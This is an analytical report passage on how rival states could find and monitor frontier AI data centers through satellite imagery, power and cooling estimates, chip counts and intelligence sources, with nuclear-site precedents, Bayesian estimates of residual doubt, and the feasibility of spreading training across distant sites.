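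The analysts say that their estimates of computer power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Here that means between 137 and 268 megawatts, or between 79,000 and 154,000 one-kilowatt chips. An error of this size affects any judgment about how long a rival has left to act. At the chip speed assumed in the first section, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about eleven weeks on 110,000 chips, eight weeks on 154,000, and nearly sixteen weeks on 79,000.

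Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes bigger errors. When the analysts applied their cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of its size. The units were air-cooled condensers. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed. The formula also does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The analysts expect this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

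The best protection against such errors is to estimate the same thing in several ways. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six sources, including a report on power and chip numbers from the developer, Crusoe. These put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and the analysts chose 147. When a company discloses how many chips it has, the analysts can estimate power from the chip count, which they consider more reliable than counting fans.

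The Federation of American Scientists' study reports that in late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz were skeptical of satellite images, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are, and how much power they use. The Omaha example supports their doubts about chips, since the type came from ownership estimates and the number depends on the type. But fans and permits have been more useful for estimating power than they expected.

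### Checking what companies claim

Analysts often first hear about a site from company announcements, which are not always accurate. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists tracked the Emirati company Khazna's construction of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite picture taken the day before showed earthworks. On April 21, 2025, the company said the steel structures were complete, but a picture from April 3 showed unfinished foundations. If Khazna meant the metal framework visible from above, that framework was only nearing completion in August. The opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

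The same study describes a case in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI had a permit for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center. In April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A permit records only what a company has said it will build, so a regulator or a rival state still has to check what is there.

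It is harder to tell from a photograph whether a finished building is operating. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst thinks ordinary images are much better for following construction, because little changes outside once the builders leave. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a record of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, northern China, relies on small clues. A satellite camera captures different colors at slightly different instants, so a spinning fan can leave colored smears in the picture. Epoch's analysts concluded from these smears and the finished structure that the first building was running in June 2025. In March 2026 they saw water vapor above some of its cooling towers. A second building had its cooling towers by then, but they saw no vapor and a crane still stood over it, so they did not count it as fully operational. They counted it as fully operational in May,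 when they saw smears on the fans and cars parked in front.

Thermal cameras could make it easier to tell whether a data center is running. Epoch AI's analysts sometimes use thermal images taken by drones to determine when a site has started up, but a foreign analyst can rarely arrange for someone to fly a drone nearby. Satellites can also record heat. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details as small as 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst expects heat from roofs, chillers and substations to be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research. Even a clear thermal image would show only that machines were running, not what they were used for, because servers running a chatbot also give off heat.

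### How much the public record covers

When the hub launched in November 2025, it covered about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had delivered, a share Epoch AI put at about 15 percent. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a unit that lets analysts add up different kinds of chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, also based on Epoch AI's data, put the share at 26 percent at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44 percent in September, when the hub had 86 sites. The latest estimate, given in the previous section, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because the share is one estimate, the computing power at known sites, divided by another, the computing power of all the chips sold.

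The analysts mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024 and generally include a site only if it will reach roughly 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States, so the other half of the world's AI computing is not necessarily hidden. They also looked for the largest sites first, and *Largest AI Data Center* therefore concludes that there are unlikely to be many bigger than those on the list. This inference is reasonable for the United States, where tips come steadily from reporters, permits and utilities, but weaker for countries where tips are rare.

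The table gives the computer power and total computing of four of the largest known sites and of Huawei's site at Horinger, using the latest figures from Epoch AI. The last column is total computing divided by computer power.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Power for computers (MW) | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
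| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate, Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

To estimate a site's computing power, analysts need to know which chips it uses as well as how many megawatts it draws. A megawatt in New Carlisle provides only about two-thirds as much computing as one in Abilene, and a megawatt in Horinger provides less than half as much as one in any of the three largest American sites except New Carlisle. Ranking sites by the size of their cooling plants would put New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2, run by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), although Colossus 2 has a third more computing power.

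The fifth-largest known site by power, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, has 473 megawatts. The top five together have about a quarter of the 15.1 gigawatts at all 96 sites. The other 91 average about 120 megawatts each, which is still enough for a substantial training run.

The ranking also changes quickly. The record for the most powerful single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Fairwater in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Construction has tended to lag behind such forecasts. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027. It also expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, but that site had reached 1.1 million by November.

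Even a good record has gaps. The hub tends to miss small data centers, which together could provide a great deal of computing. This matters if a developer can divide one training effort among them. Counting turbines also can't identify a site's tenants. A table from Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, xAI's first large Memphis site, and Anthropic as its user. Capacity also overstates consumption, since the sites draw on average 60 to 80 percent of the power they could, according to Epoch AI. The analysts publish no measure of how much of that power goes to training.

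### The United States, China and the countries between

Threats under MAIM are supposed to be mutual, so each side needs to see the other's sites. Public information is much better on American sites than on Chinese ones. A Chinese intelligence officer can start with the same free database as anyone else, then read the permits behind it, local governments' tax agreements with developers, and grid operators' forecasts of new demand. American owners also publicize their sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the database's conclusion that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were operating at Colossus 2, based on Musk's posts and images of a battery installation and connected turbines.

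Some American sites are less well documented because state and local rules differ and many permits are not online. But an analyst in Beijing can already find the locations and rough sizes of most of the largest American training sites.

China publishes less, but outsiders have still measured the Horinger site building by building. An official ceremony marked the start of work in October 2023, and satellite images showed the land being cleared. The cooling equipment suggested AI work in two zones but not in a third. A local government notice later reported a completion filing for another building, and the analysts added three months for installing servers. Photographs can't show how full the racks are, so the chip count relies partly on reports that racks in the area are about 76 percent full. The analysts conclude that the site has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

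Their record of Horinger has seven high-resolution images from nearly three years. The site's estimated power rose from 87 to 170 megawatts between the June and August 2026 updates because one more building had started up. The record counts that building from August 18, when the analysts had a picture of its fans turning, although it may have started earlier. Globaïa's charts make this limitation visible by marking every date on which somebody looked at a site, and the line between those marks is inferred.

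Other Chinese projects are known mainly through leaks. TNW's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* cites a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the AI developer Z.AI has started to operate part of a one-gigawatt hub for training its models. Bloomberg did not name the exact chips, and Z.AI did not comment. TechNode (2026) reports, also from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use them to answer users and has no current plans to train models on them. An image of the finished building could confirm its size, but evidence of its purpose would still depend on the sources.

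Analysts can also estimate China's total computing power by counting chips instead of looking for buildings. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal purchases from foreign suppliers and gets about 460,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 395,000 to 570,000. Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. The gap between the low and high figures, 1.3 million, is larger than the computing power of Colossus 2. Smuggled chips probably went to many buyers, so the gap is not evidence of an unseen site that large, but the public count of Chinese chips is too uncertain to rule one out.

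China also has less AI computing to find. According to Epoch AI, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Because China has fewer chips and smaller sites, American analysts have fewer places to watch. The United States would also gain less by threatening any one site, as long as China's leading models come from sites like these.

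A data center in a third country can serve another country's AI project. The Decoder reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Aolani, a company involved in the arrangement, says its customers do not own the chips. An American analyst looking for Chinese training sites would therefore have to look in Malaysia as well.

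In the Gulf, foreign partners and public money encourage announcements, and images like those of Ajman can help check them. Rival governments are also watching. On April 3, 2026, an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a video threatening OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. According to TNW (2026), the video cuts from a blurred satellite view to sharp night footage, with the message "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Finding the campus took little intelligence work, because OpenAI and its partners had announced it in May 2025 as a one-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 (TechSpot). A blank spot on a free map may also just be an old picture. The video is better evidence that Iran wanted the owners to know it had found the campus, which a threat requires. *Iran's Stargate Threat* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) points out that Iranian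 drones and missiles had already attacked commercial data centers in the region.

### What intelligence agencies can add

Governments do not publish how well they see each other's data centers, so outsiders have to infer their abilities. A major intelligence agency can do whatever Epoch AI can do with commercial images and public documents. The obstacles that an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists lists for private researchers are mostly matters of money and access. A recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, clouds can block the view, and interpreting the result takes years of practice. A state with its own satellites can photograph a suspicious site every few days, use radar to see through clouds, and assign trained staff to interpret the images.

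A national agency would have a larger advantage in finding sites without a tip. The analyst regards automatic searching as mostly conceptual, because it would need a great many images to train a specialized model and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. A national agency has the images and can check thousands of false alarms. It also has time to search, since construction at the sites Epoch AI tracked when it launched its hub took between one and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of total power. Washington and Beijing would each very likely photograph a project of that size, built in the open, at least once in a year.

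Smaller sites are harder to find. Epoch AI warns that some will be too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and the Federation of American Scientists' analyst notes that they can occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings without the distinctive features of a large campus. Better cameras don't help much with such buildings, so an agency would need other sources, such as purchase records, electricity data, intercepted messages or informants. Its advantage over private researchers would come mostly from having those sources.

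A rare public statement suggests that the United States has such sources on at least one Chinese developer. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American export rules bar from China. The official believed the chips were "likely clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia", according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that might reveal its use of American chips, and declined to say how the government knew this.

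If the official was right, the government knew the user, the type of chip and what the chips had been doing, none of which Epoch AI could have learned from a satellite image of the building. The government probably learned this from people, messages or supply records. The word "likely" leaves some doubt about the location, which is the only part of the claim that a satellite could help to check. The official also had a policy to defend and gave no evidence. The basic claim was not new. According to The Decoder, the news site The Information had reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Washington may have known much more than the press, or it may have been confirming what reporters had already found.

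Either way, the official was describing a model that DeepSeek had already trained. For MAIM, the information has to arrive while the work is still under way, and the statement doesn't indicate when the government got it. In 2026, Jacob Stokes of CNAS was still urging American agencies to begin assessing what intelligence they would need for that purpose. His advice suggests that they had no settled way to connect particular Chinese sites with particular dangerous projects, though he may not know what they have already done in secret.

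## Whether a large AI data center could be kept secret

Epoch AI's analysts usually start their search for a data center with a tip, such as a company announcement or a permit. A government that wanted to hide a data center would publish neither, so a rival would have to look for it with its own satellites, spies and records. The rival might miss the site, or see the building and mistake its purpose. Both cases count as hidden computing, which means AI chips in use at a site whose existence or purpose rivals do not know.

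*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) was an early attempt to list what could expose such a site. It describes ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and data centers, with historical precedents and possible ways to evade each. Some are national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, which a state can use to watch another without its consent. The rest need either the suspected state's approval or special rules for advanced chips. MAIM starts without an agreement, so a rival has only national technical means at first.

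In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory sorted the measures in eight proposals, including the 2024 survey, into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. The proposals concentrate on the first task. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as dangerous projects need less computing power. An agreement with good chip tracking would need only one thorough search, when it took effect, because no new chips could reach hidden sites afterwards. Without an agreement, a rival has to keep searching for as long as the other side can get chips.

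### What a large site gives away

A large AI data center's electricity use is a strong but not certain clue to its existence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A Chinese site with the same mix of chips as Huawei's at Horinger would need about 210 megawatts for the same computing. Either site would also need cooling equipment on the same scale. MIRI's researchers suggest looking for large sites by monitoring power grids and off-grid generation, but they note that a state may be able to generate that much power covertly.

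Construction takes a year or more and exposes a site while rivals still have time to act. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the extreme case of a frontier-scale data center on the seabed. It concludes that such a site might go completely undetected once it was running, but that rivals looking for it would be much more likely to find it during construction or maintenance. The main obstacle to such a site would be the hands-on repair work that large training runs need. If even a seabed site is most exposed during construction and maintenance, a campus on land should be too.

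Chip shipments also leave evidence. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough for only a few hundred high-end chips. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and news reports point to far more, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. If Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 is right, more than half of the smuggled computing left no public trace.

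A data center also needs many specialized parts besides chips. Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden sites. They expect satellite images and news reports to be most useful when inspectors can visit suspicious sites, but MAIM gives rivals no right to do so.

A large site needs builders, technicians and researchers, and any of them may talk. MIRI's researchers rate human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and careless employees, as highly feasible and available within a year.

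Cankaya argues in *Are you secretly training AI?* that a state might mask any one of these signs but would find it hard to mask them all. The essay began as a four-week course project in 2024 and contains no data, but a hypothetical example illustrates the reasoning. If a site gives off five independent clues and a rival has a 40 percent chance of noticing each, the chance of missing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. This calculation depends on the clues being independent, but a government determined to keep the site secret would try to hide all of them, so a rival that missed one would be more likely to miss the rest.

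### How small a secret site could be

A smaller site gives off weaker signs. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can still find most facilities of about 10,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. If a state does try to hide a site, they think rivals cannot rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

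The 10,000 figure rests on one piece of open research, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images identified every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Epoch AI's compilers start to miss sites below 100 megawatts, but they have to search a whole country, which is harder than recognizing a data center in a picture. An intelligence agency may do better than either, but a site whose owner is hiding it may be harder to recognize than any in Clymer's sample.

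What a state could do with a site this small depends on the task. Running at a third of their advertised speed, 100,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in three months to a year, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. With 10,000, the run would take two and a half to nearly ten years. A state that had to train its most capable model from scratch would therefore want a site near or above the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, where secrecy is hardest.

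But a developer might not need to hide the whole project. It could train a model openly at a known site, and rivals would have no obvious reason to object. The hidden site would only need to run copies of that model as automated researchers and test their ideas, which can start with fewer chips than training, though more chips would make the research faster. Nobody has established how many chips an intelligence recursion would need, so the size of the smallest dangerous site is uncertain, as is the size of the smallest detectable one.

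As chips improve and developers learn to do more with each one, a project of a given ability fits into a smaller building, which makes it easier to hide. This helps a state less if it wants to overtake everyone else, since its rivals can apply the same improvements to much larger clusters.

### How much computing a secret project could gather

One way to estimate the maximum size of a secret project is to count the chips whose owners are unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to others. The two researchers expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

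The bound is loose because identifying a chip's owner does not locate the chip, and a government that controls a company could move the company's chips without changing the recorded owner. But the unaccounted chips probably belong to many unconnected buyers, and gathering them in one place would create new evidence.

The most detailed estimates come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips into data centers that each can audit. The group estimates that a Chinese effort to hold back computing, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent interval that assumes both governments act competently,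 and it is quoted in a comment below a companion post, *Additional research for Plan A*.

The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which a reply describes as the figure before accounting for detection. That is more than Colossus 2 has today but less than 1 percent of the roughly 200 million that the scenario assumes will exist at the start of 2029. In the scenario's storyline, the secret project has about 500,000.

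Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of *Plan A*, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. He writes that if a state put the other 1.5 percent into a military AI project, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the hidden share is small and computing is a main driver of progress. The plan also limits research into better algorithms, because those algorithms could leak to a secret project, but lets the audited data centers grow, because chips are harder to leak. One reader asked what would stop the secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms by itself.

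According to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, the scenario puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and moves fast enough at under 10 percent, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. The reader objects that China might gain simply by slowing the United States down, even if the secret project failed. The estimate also combines two chances, so it does not mean that searchers would probably find the site. For example, a project with a 50 percent chance of staying hidden and a 15 percent chance of then moving fast enough would succeed less than 8 percent of the time.

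These numbers apply only partly to MAIM, because they are based on a scenario with inspectors, open customer records and joint control of chip factories, all of which a rival under MAIM would lack. Without them, a state could probably hide more than 1.4 percent. But its secret project would be competing against rivals that had not slowed down and had many times more chips. Under MAIM, hidden computing is most useful to a state that is already among the leaders and fears an attack on its known sites. The group admits to "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says its members' intuitions differed while they were writing the scenario.

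### The military complex in Beijing

Joe Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex under construction in southwest Beijing might contain an AI campus. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and edits the China-Russia Report. His account of the site comes from the Financial Times, which described it in January 2025 as a wartime command center. The site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction.

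Webster also argues from motive and suitability. A command center would explain heavy security, the complex is far larger than the 92 acres he gives for Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, and developers prefer to train on one large site. None of this is evidence of a data center, because many guarded places are big enough to contain one and Webster mentions no chip deliveries, power supply or cooling plant that would distinguish this complex. He did what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review and concedes that there is "no public evidence" of large-scale AI computing there. The article's picture of excavators at the site came from ChatGPT.

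He also remarks that a Chinese government committed to a secret program would try to conceal the evidence. This is true, but if one expects to find no evidence, no search can rule out the suspicion. The complex also shows a limit on secrecy, since outsiders noticed the construction and could measure its area, and only its use is in question.

### Nuclear sites that rivals found, missed and imagined

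Governments have hidden nuclear facilities from each other for decades. Iran, for example, built an underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it on September 25, 2009, four days after Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, that a new plant existed. American officials said their agencies had been watching it for several years. When inspectors visited in October 2009, Iran had not yet installed any centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It began enriching there in December 2011, more than two years after the plant was made public.

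Syria came closer to keeping a reactor secret. According to American officials, it began building one at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert, in 2001. They had seen the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was until they received photographs of the interior in the spring of 2007. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on September 6, 2007, when it was nearly ready to operate but had no fuel.

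Two other cases were false alarms. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies suspected a secret nuclear complex under a mountain at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. After months of negotiation, American inspectors went there in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, with some dissent, that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. United Nations inspectors returned that November, and on March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later, and in 2004 their investigators reported that Iraq had no chemical or biological stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

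Known sites such as Fordow and Al Kibar cannot provide a detection rate, because they exclude any that nobody has found. Late discoveries suggest that some sites were missed. When the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, the most closely watched nuclear site in the country. It had installed them in an existing building, apparently in the nineteen months since it had expelled inspectors.

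Private researchers now search too. In July 2021, one of them publicly identified a field of missile silos near Hami, in western China, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* credits images from Planet, a company that says its satellites photograph all the Earth's land every day. American agencies may already have known about the silos.

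A large AI data center is easier for a rival to find than a centrifuge hall, but its purpose is harder to confirm. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow was small and needed little electricity, whereas a frontier training site needs hundreds of megawatts and a correspondingly large cooling plant. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect, and the IAEA found some at Al Kibar after Syria had cleared the ruins. Computing leaves no residue, and thousands of ordinary data centers use the same machines. The IAEA also had a legal right to ask questions in Iran and Syria, while no inspectorate has such a right over AI.

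The most important difference for MAIM is speed. At Al Kibar, about six years passed between the start of construction and the identification of the reactor, which is longer than the largest American AI campuses take to reach a gigawatt. A rival that took six years to identify an AI data center would find it already built, and perhaps a model already trained. The owner can also copy the model weights to another site, so an attack after training could destroy the building but not the model.

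### The doubt that remains after a search

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has a hidden training site. It carries out a search that would find such a site 80 percent of the time, and finds nothing. In 1,000 such situations before the search, 100 would involve a hidden site, and the search would miss 20 of them. It would also find nothing in the 900 situations without one. A hidden site therefore exists in 20 of the 920 situations where the search finds nothing, so the chance that the rival has one is now about 2 percent.

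In general, if *p* is the chance before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would find an existing site:

remaining doubt = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

If there is initially a 10 percent chance that a hidden data center exists, a search that has a 50 percent chance of detecting it and finds nothing lowers that probability to about 5 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would require a 91 percent chance of detection, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would require 99 percent. Repeating a satellite search would help less than using a different method, such as recruiting an informant, because a satellite that missed a site once will probably miss it again.

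Nobody outside government knows *d* for a hidden data center, and governments may not know it either. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that American intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring". The wording suggests the institute considers the agencies' present methods inadequate.

A government's initial belief that a rival has a secret data center matters as much as the quality of its search. If it is 90 percent sure beforehand and thinks the search has a 50 percent chance of finding such a site, it should still be 82 percent sure after finding nothing. This may be part of why three months of weapons inspections in Iraq changed so few minds in Washington.

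States do tolerate some doubt of this kind. The United States has gone for years without knowing all of North Korea's enrichment sites. But leaders have also treated small risks as intolerable. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Vice President Dick Cheney argued for responding to a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. A government that believed superintelligence would end its independence might treat a 2 percent chance of a hidden data center the same way.

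Such a government can do little under MAIM, because it has no building to sabotage. It could demand inspections, speed up its own AI program, or threaten something unrelated to AI. It could also lower its standard of proof and act against places that merely look suspicious, but the risk of error would then be high. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. If a government examined 1,000 such buildings and wrongly suspected 1 percent of them, it would have ten false suspects. If there were a 10 percent chance that one hidden site was among the buildings, and an 80 percent chance of recognizing it, fewer than one suspect in a hundred would be real on average.

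If a search had an 80 percent chance of detecting a hidden site, a state thinking of hiding one would have a 20 percent chance of escape, or more if the rival might fail to recognize the site's importance or disable it in time. At 20 percent, a state that weighed expected gains against expected losses would be deterred only if it valued success at less than four times what it would lose by failing. At 50 percent, it would be deterred only if it stood to lose more than it would gain. If its leaders accepted such odds, the rival would be wrong to assume a 10 percent chance of a hidden site before searching. If the right figure were 50 percent, a search with an 80 percent chance of detection that found nothing would still leave about a 17 percent chance that a site existed.

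## Whether training could be spread across many sites

A state that fears sabotage can divide one training effort among several distant sites instead of hiding a single site, so that a rival has more places to find and attack. Strategists call this dispersal. If it works well enough, it undermines the first premise of the argument for MAIM, that frontier training needs a few very large sites. Its success depends mostly on how much data the chips have to exchange, and how often.

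### Why developers keep the chips together

The chips in a training run have to work in step, exchanging lists of proposed changes to the model's weights, called gradients. In pretraining, when a model learns from a vast body of text, each chip computes a gradient from its own slice of the data. The chips average their gradients after each batch, which happens several times a second according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

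A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, if the machines had ordinary home connections that upload 60 megabits a second:

time for one exchange = 2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

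The factor of two covers sending and receiving. V3's training took about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Connections inside a modern data center are thousands of times faster.

Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that putting the chips together also makes repairs easier. He cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a site with a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes.

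### Exchanging less often

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method that avoids constant communication between sites. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. It then sends the total change in its weights since the last exchange. The system averages these changes, uses the average to update a shared model, and sends the new weights back to every site.

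If the sites exchange data every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less of it. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments exchanged data that rarely with only a small loss in quality.

Developers can also send less data in each exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, exchanging every 30 steps. In a full exchange, each participant would have had to send about 290 gigabytes. Instead, each one sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, heavily rounded, which came to about 2 gigabytes. Each participant stored most of what it had left out and added it to the next exchange, which meant that much of the information arrived late instead of being lost.

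The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them gives a worse model than training a single copy in step. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight hurts training as much as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much computing as one site, and 10,000 would need about six times as much. In Rahman's model, which he fitted to published experiments, most of the loss also comes from the number of copies. In the runs he considers, infrequent exchange wastes 2 to 10 percent of the computing and compression about 1 percent, while averaging many copies can waste 10 to 85 percent.

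The loss in quality from spreading out training seems to shrink as models grow. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divided chips at Google into eight groups and got about the same test scores as with ordinary training, on models of up to 9 billion weights. In a smaller experiment, *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) linked three supercomputers and got a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for a centralized run (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The paper concludes that training across sites is valuable today because it combines scattered machine time, not because it competes with a single cluster.

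### Linked campuses of one company

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two different developments that are both called "decentralized training". Large cloud companies are joining their own clusters into one system, and volunteers are pooling machines over the internet. The cloud companies can afford to lay private fiber-optic cable, so they may not have to reduce how often their clusters exchange data.

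According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several neighboring data center buildings. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the same approach on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Microsoft went further that autumn, when it connected a new data center in Atlanta to its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away (GeekWire, *What is an AI superfactory?*). Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network and will connect more sites. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, says that training now requires "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". The company says it built the sites so far apart because of the availability of land and power. These are Microsoft's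 own claims, and its announcement did not name a model trained across both sites.

Epoch AI modeled a 10-gigawatt training run, about ten times the capacity of the largest site known today, divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The chips would take about 4.8 seconds to process each batch of data. Light would travel the length of the network in 24 milliseconds, and with enough cable the sites could exchange their results in about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips did nothing else during the exchange, training would take only about 5 percent longer. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

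This result depends on the batch size. The analysts assume 1.1 billion tokens per batch, an extrapolation from smaller models, whereas DeepSeek used at most 63 million for V3. With batches of DeepSeek's size, each step would last about 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would lengthen training by about 80 percent. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, put the limit for an efficient three-month run with present technology at 2×10²⁸ operations, less than the 5×10²⁸ that the hypothetical run would need.

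For a rival looking for targets, though, the size of the sites matters most. The smallest of the 23 would have a capacity of about 300 megawatts, well above the size at which Epoch AI's own analysts usually find a data center from public sources. Linking the sites gives a saboteur more places to attack without making any of them hard to find.

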